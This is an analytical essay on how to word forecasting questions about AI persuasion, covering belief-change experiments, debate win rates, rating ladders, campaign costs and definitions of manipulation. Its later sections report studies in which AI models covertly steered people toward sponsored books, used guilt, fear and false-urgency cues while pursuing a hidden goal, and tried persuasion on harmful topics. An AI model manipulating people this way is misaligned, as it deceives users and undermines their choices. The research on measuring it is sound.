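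The age of the evidence explains part of the gap. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching in May 2025, and their studies used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. Seven of their 12 comparisons used single written messages instead of conversations. According to the *Science* paper, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, so those comparisons left out one of AI's main strengths. In two of the seven, participants only rated how persuasive a message seemed. Chen, Kalla and colleagues warn that such ratings seldom track how much a message changes minds.

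Chance explains only about a quarter of the variation among the 12 results, so the average of 0.02 combines studies that were measuring different things. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the rest with a statistical model that considered the AI, the format and the topic together. In that model, conversations were more persuasive than single messages, which fits the other evidence, but GPT-3 was also more persuasive than GPT-4. Neither finding should carry much weight, as the researchers caution, because the model drew five estimates from only 12 results.

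A larger and newer comparison found AI more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 19,145 people. Chatbots raised the share of people who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points.

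The new study did not measure the human effect for the minimum wage, because the video failed to load and participants saw a blank page. The researchers instead used a result from their earlier study, where a similar advertisement had an effect of 9.7 points. They then gave more weight to earlier participants who resembled the new ones, which reduced the human effect to 5.9 points. The adjustment is reasonable, but it raised the AI's lead from 3.9 points to 7.7, so a question asking whether the lead would exceed 5 points would have resolved differently without it.

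More fundamentally, the humans made their case by video, while the AI did so in conversation. The video lasted 30–60 seconds and was not interactive. The typical chatbot conversation ran to seven turns, with 614 words from the AI. This is a fair comparison for a campaign choosing between buying advertisements and chatbots, but it does not test whether AI persuades better than a person in the same chat window. The second of the two benchmark experiments included no human persuasion. It ranked the models, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 first and Grok 4 last.

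Much of the same team had found a tie in 2025, when they tested Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 against human videos. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to better models. They may be right, but the chatbots in the 2025 experiments typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation and had different instructions. If the number of claims matters as much as Hackenburg's experiments suggest, some of the improvement could come from longer conversations. Running an old model with the new instructions would help separate the two explanations.

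Instructions also affect results in less predictable ways. The benchmark used the same information prompt that had worked best in the *Science* experiments. The prompt increased the effects of Claude and Grok but nearly halved GPT-5's, from 20.4 points to 11.0. A question about "GPT-5" could therefore have resolved either way depending on a prompt that most forecasters would never see.

For a forecast about live text conversations in 2027, the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues should count for much more than the meta-analysis, because they used recent models and gave both sides the same task. The meta-analysis is still a useful warning about questions that any persuasion study could resolve. Many researchers will go on testing single messages and older models, and some of those studies will find a tie.

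### What the measure gets wrong

Everyone in these experiments agreed to take part, and nearly everyone was paid. The people being persuaded in Hackenburg's study earned about £12 an hour and had to stay for at least two turns. The AI's lead held in 45 of 49 subgroups, which makes it unlikely that one unusual kind of volunteer produced it. But none of the subgroups contained people who would refuse to discuss politics with a stranger online. Payment may also favour the AI. If its advantage comes from long messages full of claims, it depends on people reading them, and someone who isn't being paid might stop after the first paragraph.

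Around 5% of persuadees dropped out before giving a final answer, and in the first two studies they were more likely to leave conversations with humans than with the AI. This could distort the comparison if, for example, the people who left were the least willing to change their minds. The researchers recalculated the AI's lead under the least favourable assumptions about who had left, and it stayed above zero. That is more reassuring for a question about whether the AI has any lead than for one with a threshold of 5.

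Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. A polite person might report a shift of a few points because someone has just spent 15 minutes arguing with them. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites an experiment by Mummolo and Peterson, with over 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the results. Politeness is also a weak explanation for the AI's lead over human persuaders, because participants would presumably be polite to them too.

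It is harder to rule out that politeness inflated the size of each effect. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that politeness would not last for months, which is a good reason to think the 1.9 points that remained were real changes in belief. The other 11 points could reflect beliefs that faded, or could partly reflect answers that people never quite believed.

What researchers tell people beforehand can change the result. Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiments found no detectable difference between a chatbot that introduced itself as an AI and one that introduced itself as a human. A warning seems to protect people better than a label does. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), researchers showed a general warning to randomly chosen participants before an AI tried to change their views, and found that it offered some protection. If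 warnings become common, the same AI, with the same skill, could score lower in 2028 than in 2026.

The AI's lead over a human persuader also depends on how much people agree at the start, because the scale stops at 100. If an AI always closes a fifth of the distance between a person's answer and full agreement, and a human closes a tenth, then with people who start at 30 the AI gains 14 points and the human 7, a lead of 7. With people who start at 80, the gains are 4 and 2, a lead of 2. A question with a 5-point threshold would therefore resolve YES for an unpopular policy and NO for a popular one, although neither persuader's skill has changed. Real results show the same tendency. In the *Science* paper, the estimated effect of a fully optimised AI was 15.9 points across all participants, but 26.1 points among those who disagreed at the start.

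Researchers may be less likely to publish dull results. Hölbling and colleagues checked for this with two tests. One found signs that small studies gave systematically different results from large ones, and the other found no sign of missing studies. Neither test is very informative with only 12 results. Preregistration helps with each study, but a question can still resolve on a chance finding. If AI had no advantage and 20 teams each ran a sound experiment, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one found a statistically significant lead for the AI. A question that resolves YES if *any* study finds such a lead therefore becomes more likely to do so as more teams run experiments.

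### Changing minds and getting signatures

People do not always act on the opinions they give in surveys. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* tested whether a conversation with an AI would lead people to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

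So AI can change behaviour, but the researchers did not find a link between how much it changed people's attitudes and how much it changed what they did. In the first experiment, they compared 15 versions of the AI persuader, and the versions that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the second experiment, the correlation across eight persuasion strategies was 0.18.

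Those correlations could easily miss a moderate relationship. With only 15 versions to compare, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight strategies it is wider still. The results for particular strategies are more convincing. In the first experiment, telling the AI to provide information nearly tripled its effect on support for the petitions but made almost no difference to signatures. In the second, the information strategy had the smallest effect on signatures of the eight, at 16.2 points. The largest effect, 23.7 points, came from an AI that could mix all the techniques.

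The explanation may lie in who was affected. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Winning over opponents and getting supporters to act are different tasks, and an AI could be much better at one of them. An opinion survey would miss nearly all of the effect that matters to people trying to mobilise supporters.

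So far, the AI has been more persuasive than the human canvassers, whether researchers measured attitudes or behaviour. But only one experiment has compared them with money at stake, and its researchers gave the AI a different strategy in that experiment, built around what a donation would achieve. Anyone who wants to forecast votes, purchases or donations should ask about those directly.

### What it costs to get a conversation

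An AI can persuade only the people who talk to it, so in their 2025 paper Chen and colleagues tried to account for the cost of reaching them. They calculated the cost per persuaded voter, which is the cost of reaching one person divided by the chance that doing so changes their view. The change they measured was in support for a policy, not in how people voted.

The researchers first estimated the cost of persuading someone with advertisements. Showing an online video to a thousand people costs about $50 in an election season, or 5 cents a view. In their experiment, a human-made video still had an effect of about 5 percentage points a month later. But people who see an advertisement online are less attentive than paid participants, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain outside the experiment. The median answer was 14%. The researchers used the lowest answer,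 1%, which means that persuading one person takes 2,000 views and costs $100.

They then measured the cost of a chatbot conversation by recruiting people in several ways. Advertising on Meta's platforms cost $3.68 per conversation, including the cost of running the AI. Offering people a dollar to chat reduced that to $2.64, and recruiting through Prolific, a site for paid survey participants, cost $2.39. Assuming the full 5-point effect, one conversation in 20 persuades somebody, so the cost per persuaded voter is $48 to $74.

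The calculation that makes chatbots look cheaper cuts the advertisements' effect by 99% but leaves the chatbots' effect unchanged. If both kept 14% of their effect, the experts' median, the cost would be about $7 for advertisements and $340 to $530 for chatbots. That probably overstates the chatbots' cost, since someone who chooses to start a conversation is more attentive than someone waiting for a video to end. Newer models are also more persuasive, which might cut the chatbots' cost by a third. Either could be cheaper, depending on the discount for chatbots, which the researchers did not measure.

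The bigger obstacle is getting enough people to talk to the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote it at least two messages. The researchers estimate that showing the advertisement to half of all American adults would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people, and that paying every American on Prolific to take part would persuade 5,500.

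Ben Tappin, one of the researchers behind the *Science* paper, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that studies of persuasion concentrate on how persuasive messages are when they should concentrate on how many people see them. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the best messages are rarely ten times as persuasive as average ones.

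*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment from the summer of 2026, in which researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to invite them to use a chat platform. Here too, few people enrolled (4,423, or fewer than one in a thousand), even though the researchers paid participants for each weekly survey and later for each week with at least ten conversations. The effect on political views was small despite the repeated contact. This seriously challenges the expectation that the results of a 14-minute debate will add up over months of ordinary use. It doesn't contradict the laboratory experiments, because covert influence is a different task from open argument, but it suggests that a forecaster should not multiply the laboratory effects by the number of people who use chatbots.

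### Writing the measurement into the criteria

The unit needs the most care, because "percentage points" has meant three things: points on an agreement scale, people per hundred who come to support a policy, and pence per pound donated. The choice of unit can determine how a question resolves. In the first 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot's effect was equivalent to about 9 points on a 0–100 scale when they averaged three questions about immigration. The effect was about 13 percentage points when measured as the share of people who supported one of those policies.

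The criteria should also require a human comparator in the same experiment and the same medium, which would exclude videos and figures borrowed from earlier studies. If researchers test several AIs, forecasters need to know whether the average or the best one counts, since the best of six will look good partly by luck. A minimum sample size would also help. Hackenburg and colleagues aimed for about 1,000 conversations per human comparator, and their estimate for the canvassers was still uncertain by 1.6 points either way. With 250 conversations per group, the uncertainty would be roughly twice that, and chance would often decide whether a result passed a 5-point threshold.

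Starting attitudes can be handled by asking for a result among people who began below the middle of the scale, although this is practical only if researchers usually report one. Otherwise the writer can require several issues, so that a single very popular or unpopular policy doesn't decide the outcome. Put together, the part of the criteria that deals with measurement might read:

> The experiment must randomly assign adults to a live text conversation with an AI, one with a professional persuader, or a control conversation on an unrelated subject. It must cover at least five issues and include at least 1,000 completed conversations with professionals. The outcome is agreement on a 0–100 scale immediately after the conversation. Resolvers will convert other scales in proportion. The AI's lead is its persuasive effect minus the professionals', averaged over all AIs tested, in the main preregistered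 analysis. The question resolves YES if the estimated lead is at least 5.0 points, whatever its confidence interval.

A repeat of Hackenburg's canvasser study would meet these conditions, and the question would resolve YES if the repeat found the same 5.9-point lead. The seven-model benchmark would not qualify, because the humans in it appeared only on video.

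## Debate win rates as the measure

Organisers score debates in at least three ways, and the same debate can have a different winner under each. This complicates forecasts of debate wins, which look easier than forecasts of a 5-point shift on an agreement scale because a debate usually has a winner by the end of the evening.

In British Parliamentary debating, the format of the world championships, trained judges rank four teams and score each speech. *DebateBench* (2025), a dataset for testing whether language models can predict those decisions, contains 256 speeches from 32 such debates. An AI team that came first in 40% of them would be doing well, since chance gives 25%, but a team that won 40% of its two-sided debates would be losing more often than it won.

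Researchers often ask raters to score each side on qualities such as clarity or use of evidence. Some organisers instead poll the audience before and after the debate, and the side that gains more support wins.

In 2019, IBM's Project Debater, a machine built for live debates, debated the champion debater Harish Natarajan in San Francisco on whether to subsidise preschools. According to Fortune (2019), spectators voted Natarajan the winner but said the machine had enriched their knowledge more. A forecast question that asked only whether the machine would "do better" could have resolved either way.

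An invented debate shows how far the scores can diverge. An AI argues that a town should ban cars from its centre, and a human argues against:

| Scored by | Result | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Three judges | 3 votes to 0 | AI |
| Average quality rating, out of 100 | 82 to 71 | AI |
| Four listeners' agreement with the ban, before → after | 20→20, 35→35, 60→60, 85→85 | Nobody |

The AI's win rate is 100%, but it changed none of the listeners' minds about the ban, because they had decided years ago. The judges may well be right that the AI debated better. Perhaps it answered every objection and the human forgot to mention the shopkeepers.

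Because listeners hear both sides of a debate, their views can end up unchanged even when both speakers are persuasive. If the AI's speech alone would have raised agreement by 10 points and the human's alone would have lowered it by 10, the debate leaves the audience where it started. The audience's shift therefore measures the difference between the two speakers' effects. An experiment with a control group measures each speaker's effect separately.

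AI judges make debates cheaper to score but add another source of error. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), a paper on an automated debating system, reports a turn in which the system argued for the same side as the user it was meant to oppose. The official annotators failed that turn on all four criteria, while six AI judges passed it on all four. One example can't show how often this happens, but it is a good reason for resolution criteria to require human judges.

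### Half the votes against experienced debaters

*This House Debates AI*, which Belluzzo and colleagues presented at the language-technology conference LREC in May 2026, provides the closest thing to a proper win rate for AI against skilled humans. A language model faced 20 experienced human debaters in 100 written debates of six turns each. Five raters read each debate with the names removed, chose a winner and scored the debaters from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities. The AI's win rate was 51.2%.

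The 51.2% figure fits the individual ratings, because 256 of 500 votes is exactly 51.2%. It can't be a share of 100 whole debates, which would give a whole number. A debate can go 5–0 or 3–2, so if a majority of raters decides each debate, the AI could have won as few as 19 debates or as many as 85 with the same 256 votes. Both extremes would need a very strange pattern of votes, but 45 or 57 wins would not. A question that asked whether the AI would "win more than half its debates" could therefore resolve NO on a study with a 51.2% win rate.

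The uncertainty also depends on what counts as one observation. If all 500 votes were independent, the standard error would be √(0.512 × 0.488 / 500), or about 2.2 points, and the 95% interval would run from 46.8% to 55.6%. But five people who read the same debate will tend to agree. If they always agreed, there would effectively be only 100 observations, and the interval would run from 41.4% to 61.0%. The correct width is probably between these two, and perhaps greater than both, because only 20 humans took part and some were better than others. Both intervals are compatible with the AI being slightly worse than its opponents or clearly better. If seven of the votes for the AI had gone to its opponents, its win rate would have been below half.

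The AI ranked sixth among the 21 debaters on quality scores, which are separate from the win rate. This ranking is shaky because each human averaged only five debates. The AI generally scored higher than humans on presentation, such as clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on most measures of substance, including evidence and convincingness. A fluent speaker can win votes for polish that would not change a listener's mind.

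There is some evidence that win rates are related to persuasion, though. The raters also gave their own views before and after reading, and these tended to shift towards the side they had picked as the winner, whether human or AI. But the same person supplied both the verdict and the views, and someone who has just voted for one side may want to sound consistent.

The model was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, almost two years before the study came out. A forecaster who expected "AI" to win 70% of its debates in a study published in 2026 might have been right about the AI of 2026 and still been scored as wrong, because the study tested an older model. The criteria can prevent this by requiring a model released less than a year before the debates.

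Win rates for 2026 models against skilled humans are hard to find. In October 2026, two teams debated in Beijing about whether people still need to learn programming. *AI辩手嘴皮子有多厉害* (2026), a report in 北京日报 (Beijing Daily), doesn't give the result, which would have been weak evidence anyway because each team had two doctoral students and two AI agents. The best recent evidence on skilled debaters is the 4.6-point AI lead over elite debaters that Hackenburg and colleagues found, but they measured change in belief, and nobody judged the arguments. Some of AI's apparent move from a tie to a clear lead in two years could therefore come from the change in measure. Finding out would require a study that collected both verdicts and belief change with the same new model.

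### What the 64.4% is a share of

The most widely quoted figure about AI in debates comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, which measured changes in the debaters' own opinions. Each of the 900 participants argued for a randomly assigned side and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, so the person being persuaded was the opponent. The figure looks like a win rate, but no judge chose a winner in any of the 600 debates.

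The researchers first put all the answers on one scale. If a participant had argued for the proposition, they replaced the answer *A* with 6 − *A*, so that a higher number always meant more agreement with the opponent. They then used a statistical model to compare people's final answers, taking their starting views into account. For people who had faced GPT-4 armed with their personal data, the odds of a higher answer were 1.812 times those of people who had faced a human. The 64.4% follows from that ratio:

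1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

The win rate compares pairs of people who started with the same view, one of whom debated GPT-4 with personal data and the other a human. GPT-4 and the human persuader did not debate each other. Excluding pairs in which both people ended up agreeing with their opponents equally, the person who debated GPT-4 was more persuaded in an estimated 64.4% of pairs.

Ties matter because a five-point scale produces many of them. If 40 of every 100 pairs were tied, GPT-4 would have been more persuasive in about 39 and the human in about 21. The figure also has a wide margin of error. Converting the ends of the researchers' interval in the same way gives 56% to 72%. For GPT-4 without personal data, the same conversion gives 55%, with a range of 46% to 64%.

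The coverage left out most of this. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* describes GPT-4 as "64% more persuasive" in its summary and as more persuasive "64% of the time" in its press release. The press release is closer to correct, but it leaves out the ties. Gizmodo reported that GPT-4 "reliably wins debates". Even a specialist paper, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), calls the number a "success rate", as if GPT-4 had persuaded 64.4% of the people it talked to.

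*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) put the increase in odds at 81.7% in an earlier draft, which Croft (2024) also misreported as "81.7 per cent more persuasive than any human". Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of people would give a high answer after debating a human, the odds are 0.25. Raising them by 81.7% gives about 0.45, which is a chance of 31%. That is a large effect, but it is 11 percentage points, and the comparison was with average crowd workers.

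In the researchers' simpler analysis, GPT-4 with personal data moved people 0.36 points further towards its side on the five-point scale than humans did. Part of that gap exists because the humans did so badly. In every other condition, debates tended to push people away from their opponent's side and towards the side they had been told to argue. Having to defend a position may harden it, and ordinary listeners don't have to defend one. GPT-4 could have outperformed human debaters in this experiment without persuading anyone, by provoking less resistance.

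The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, a handicap that later AIs did not have. The humans wrote more, so GPT-4's lead can't have come from writing more than its opponents, which is how AI seems to have beaten the elite debaters.

The study also shows why a question needs a rule about corrections. The original paper reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal data than without it. More than fifteen months later, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The difference was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.07), which fits the larger *Science* study's finding that personal information adds little. A question about personalisation would have resolved YES in 2025, and forecasters would have been scored on a result that was later withdrawn. The correction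 did not change the finding that GPT-4 outperformed humans, but the version tested dates from June 2023 and is now a historical baseline.

### A reasoning test without a listener

Some contests in argument involve no persuasion. Metaculus' *When will AI out-perform humans on argument reasoning tasks?* opened on 2 May 2020, and forecasters can enter predictions until 1 January 2027. Its answer is a date, so it can't resolve YES or NO. In one snapshot, the median prediction of 67 forecasters was March 2026, and they gave a 14% chance to dates after the start of 2030.

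In research on language models, argument reasoning usually means understanding how an argument fits together. In a typical exercise, the model gets a claim and a reason and has to identify the assumption that connects them. For example, if the argument is that a library should open on Sundays because most people work during the week, the model might have to choose whether it depends on those people being free on Sundays or on their working then too. The measure is the share of correct answers, and a forecasting question that uses it has to name the test and the human score to beat in its resolution criteria.

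An AI can pass a test of argument reasoning without talking to anyone. If the question were rewritten as "Will AI outperform humans at argument reasoning by 2027?", a YES would show that AI has one skill a persuader might use. It would provide almost no evidence about whether people change their minds, since a persuader also needs to know what a particular listener cares about, and bad arguments often persuade people. A NO would be slightly more informative, but only for someone who thinks persuasion depends on sound reasoning.

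Metaculus' *When will AI first be revealed to be superhuman at the board game Diplomacy?* (2022) comes closer to measuring persuasion. Diplomacy players negotiate in private and try to talk their rivals into moves that those rivals may regret. But good tactics also win games, so forecasters can't tell from a victory how much of it came from talking.

### From win rates to ratings

A win rate means little without knowing the opponents. Chess has dealt with this problem for decades by using Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If *p* is the chance that one player beats another, the difference between their ratings is:

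*D* = 400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A debater who wins 75% of contests against an opponent has odds of 3 to 1. The logarithm of 3 is 0.477, so the debater's rating is 191 points higher. The 51.2% from *This House Debates AI* converts to a lead of 8 points, and the wider of the two intervals runs from −60 to +78 points.

Converting win rates to rating points is useful only when several debaters share opponents. If an AI is 191 points above a club debater, who is 191 points above a novice, the AI should be 382 points above the novice. Converting that gap back to a win rate gives the AI a 90% chance of beating the novice, even if the two have never debated. This assumes that one number can describe a debater's strength, which is doubtful if an AI argues well about economics but badly about family life. It helps to assign motions at random and have each pair argue both sides, because some motions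 are much easier to defend from one side.

A ladder is a running table of such ratings, and it is usually a better basis for a forecast question than a single match because luck affects it less. An AI with a true win rate of 60% loses a single debate 40% of the time, but over 100 debates it would win more than half about 97% of the time. Project Debater's loss to Natarajan was therefore weak evidence about which was the better debater. If a question is about a particular event, such as whether an AI will win a televised final, the result of that match is the right source.

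Ladders need a lot of debates to measure win rates precisely. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) describes a pool of 200 debates among an AI debating system, other language models and ten experienced humans. If a pool of that size had 20 entrants who debated equally often, each would have 20 debates, and a 50% win rate would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take nearly 400 debates per entrant.

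Skilled humans also have to keep taking part. Elo ratings are relative, so if AIs mostly debate other AIs, a rising rating shows that an AI is beating other AIs. A question should set its threshold against named people in the same pool, chosen before the season begins. For example, an AI rated "at least 100 points above the average of last year's five finalists" would be expected to win at least about 64% of its debates against an opponent with that average rating. The criteria should require a minimum number of debates against humans and say what happens if the ladder closes, because its funders may lose interest once the AI is winning.

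Win rates are worth using when the forecaster cares about the verdict. A law firm that wants to know whether AI can win moot court cases should ask about judges' decisions, even if the spectators' opinions don't change. Win rates can also give an early indication of persuasive skill if the organisers poll neutral listeners before and after, so that forecasters can check whether the winning debaters also change minds. For Altman's prediction, a belief-change experiment is the better source even though it costs more, because an AI that wins every debate may only have become very good at pleasing judges.

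## Defining manipulation so that a question about it can be settled

Suppose two chatbots each raise someone's support for a new hospital by 10 points. One quotes the real waiting times, and the other invents a child who died in an ambulance on the way to the old hospital. A belief-change experiment gives both the same score because it measures only how far people's answers moved. A question about manipulation has to distinguish between them. Researchers have drawn this distinction based on what the persuader did, what the person being persuaded noticed or would approve of afterwards, and whether anyone ended up worse off.

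### What the persuader did

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines manipulation by its means, as influence that gets around or weakens people's capacity to reason. To make manipulation countable, the team consulted outside academics and chose eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around someone, casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. They measure the share of the AI's replies that contain at least one cue.

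A rater can mistake an honest warning for manipulation. "If you stop taking your insulin, you could die within days" is frightening but true. The researchers count an appeal to fear only if it exaggerates or invents the danger, so a rater needs some medical knowledge to apply the rule here. An AI can also mislead people without using any of the eight cues, by telling them only the true facts that suit its case. Jones and Bergen give the selective use of facts as an example of persuasion with no clear line between rational and manipulative.

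Akbulut and colleagues used a language model as a judge to look for the cues. On clear examples that experts had labelled, it was right 94.8% of the time. On a harder set, made up largely of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched human raters only 57.3% of the time. Experts also labelled a small sample of the hard cases, and the researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the language model, and −0.046 between the experts and laypeople. Researchers usually want at least 0.67. Agreement on ordinary conversations is probably better, since the sample left out the easy cases, but the hard cases will decide how a close question resolves.

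Percentage agreement can hide this problem. Suppose two raters each flag 10 replies out of 100, but only five replies are flagged by both. The raters agree on 90 replies, but they would agree on about 82 if each flagged 10 at random. Alpha is about 0.45. Criteria that depend on raters should therefore set a minimum alpha and specify what happens if the raters fall short of it.

### What the persuadee noticed, and would approve of

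Jones and Bergen also describe a philosophical account that starts from the person being influenced. People persuaded by a fair argument understand why their belief changed and endorse the new one, while people who have been manipulated feel "played" once they see what happened. This suggests measuring how many people notice the influence at the time and how many reverse their choice when they learn about it.

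Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured both. (Salvi and Horta Ribeiro also worked on the GPT-4 debates.) In January and February 2026, they had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Software randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored", and only one group learned this before choosing. Some people used an ordinary search page. The others talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with instructions that differed between groups:

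| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, AI instructed to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, AI instructed to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

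Choosing at random would have given about 20%, so putting sponsored books first had little effect. Instructing the AI to promote them more than doubled their share. Only 22.3% of people who talked to the promoting AI reported any bias, and only 14.6% did when it was also hiding its aim. The detection score is lower because people also had to name the right books. With the promoting AI, about 80% of the books they named were sponsored, and multiplying that by 22.3% gives a detection score of 17.9%.

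Asking people only whether they noticed bias is a poor test. By a calculation from the published scores, about 12% of people on the search page also reported bias, but they named sponsored books at close to the rate of chance. When the AI was hiding its aim, 14.6% of people suspected it, which is barely higher than 12%. A forecast question should at least ask how many people could say what the AI had been promoting.

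The figures do give a minimum for how many people the AI steered without their noticing. Compared with the neutral chat, promotion changed the choices of at least 34 people in every 100 (61.2 − 26.8). About 22 in 100 reported noticing any bias. Even if the AI swayed all of them, it also changed the choices of about 12 in 100 who reported none.

Labels and a warning reduced the sponsored share by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The standard errors imply a 95% interval from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of about 1, so the result doesn't show that labels are useless. The researchers also recruited the labelled group in a separate study two weeks later, which slightly weakens the comparison.

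To test endorsement, Salvi and colleagues let people keep their book or take $1 instead, then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in each group with a promoting AI, and by a non-significant 1.2 points on the search page. The researchers conclude that the AI had produced genuine conviction, since most people who had kept their book still wanted it. But only 30–39% had kept it before the reveal, so a 5-point drop is about one in seven of them. Most people, with or without a persuasive AI, cared so little about their choice that they gave it up for $1, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40.

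A definition based on endorsement has a worse problem, because very successful manipulation can produce endorsement. A cult member may hear exactly how the recruiters worked and be grateful to them. A definition based on noticing fails when someone recognises a guilt trip and gives in anyway. Independent raters can't do much about either problem, since only the persuadee can report what they noticed or would endorse. Outsiders can check whether a report is accurate, and even people who had seen the warning and the labels averaged only 35.1% on detection.

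### Whether anyone was worse off

Under a harm-based definition, persuasion counts as manipulation if the persuaded person loses something, such as money, health or a vote they would have cast differently. The measure might be the average loss compared with a control group's. This definition would wrongly count an honest adviser as manipulative for recommending a sensible fund just before the market crashes. It would also miss a chatbot that lies to a pensioner about a frozen bank account if the pensioner hangs up before losing anything.

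Two accountants would agree that someone had lost £500, but they would agree less often on whether the loss was significant, and less often still on whether a chatbot had caused it. Akbulut and colleagues used changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for harm instead of having raters judge it, since researchers can't ethically inflict real losses on volunteers. In their finance experiment, the AI pushed some people towards a risky fund and others towards a stable one, and a move counted if it was in the direction the AI had pushed. This measures influence well enough, but not necessarily harm, because a cautious investor might be glad to have been pushed towards the stable fund.

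The bookshop experiment shows how much depends on the definition. The AI seldom lied. It wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on its rivals, added caveats to the rivals, or described them so flatly that nobody would want them. Here is how the AI with plain instructions to promote would fare:

| Definition | Did it manipulate people? |
|---|---|
| Means: outright false claims | Rarely. They were only 3 points more common for sponsored books |
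| Means: any of the eight cues | Depends on the rater, who might count "readers love this one" as pressure to conform |
| Awareness: most people fail to notice | Yes. About 78% reported no bias |
| Endorsement: most people reverse their choice once they know | No. About six in seven of those who had kept their book still did |
| Harm: a significant loss | No. The worst outcome was a free book they didn't much want |

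Awareness is the most practical of these for a forecast, because researchers can measure it in an afternoon without a panel to decide what was fair. But a question based on it should be worded with "without noticing" rather than "manipulation", which readers will take to mean something worse.

### Can it, does it, and did it work?

Even with an agreed definition, "Is this AI manipulative?" could be about three things. Capability is whether the AI can manipulate people when told to. Propensity is whether it does so without being told to. Success is whether the manipulation changes what people believe or do.

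Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, investments and health supplements. One version of the AI had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative cues. Another had the same kind of goal but instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments. The researchers also ran conversations with simulated users, in some of which the AI only had to help the user decide. For public policy, the results give these answers to the question "Does Gemini 3 Pro manipulate people?":

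| What the question means | Result | Answer if the threshold is 5% of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: with instructions to manipulate | Cues in 30.3% of replies | YES |
| Propensity: with a covert goal only | Cues in 8.8% of replies | YES |
| Propensity: helping a simulated user decide | Cues in 1.9% of replies | NO |
| Success: did instructions to manipulate change more minds? | 49% of initial opponents switched sides, against 46% without those instructions and 31% with cards | No threshold applies, and the 3-point difference was not significant |

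The AI was clearly more persuasive than the cards, but giving over three times as many manipulative replies made it little or no more persuasive. The opposite happened with health supplements, where 55% of people switched preference after talking to the AI instructed to manipulate, compared with 41% for the AI without those instructions and 46% for the cards. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it isn't clear what the AI did differently in the health ones. Results in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The answer to a question that names neither a subject nor a country could therefore depend on which experiment someone happens to publish.

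A language model can count manipulative cues without recruiting participants, but the counts don't reliably predict whether manipulation succeeds. In these conversations, people were less likely to change their minds when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on their surroundings. But the AI may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, so this doesn't show that guilt backfires. The researchers also revised these correlations after finding an error in their data filtering, which is another reason to specify the version of a paper.

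The propensity to attempt persuasion can change with each new model. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a post by the research group FAR.AI, reports that in August 2025 even the most cautious model tested attempted persuasion on clearly harmful topics in about a quarter of cases. The rate was later close to zero for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it rose for Gemini. The test counts all attempts to persuade, fair or unfair, so it could settle a question about the propensity to persuade but not one about manipulation.

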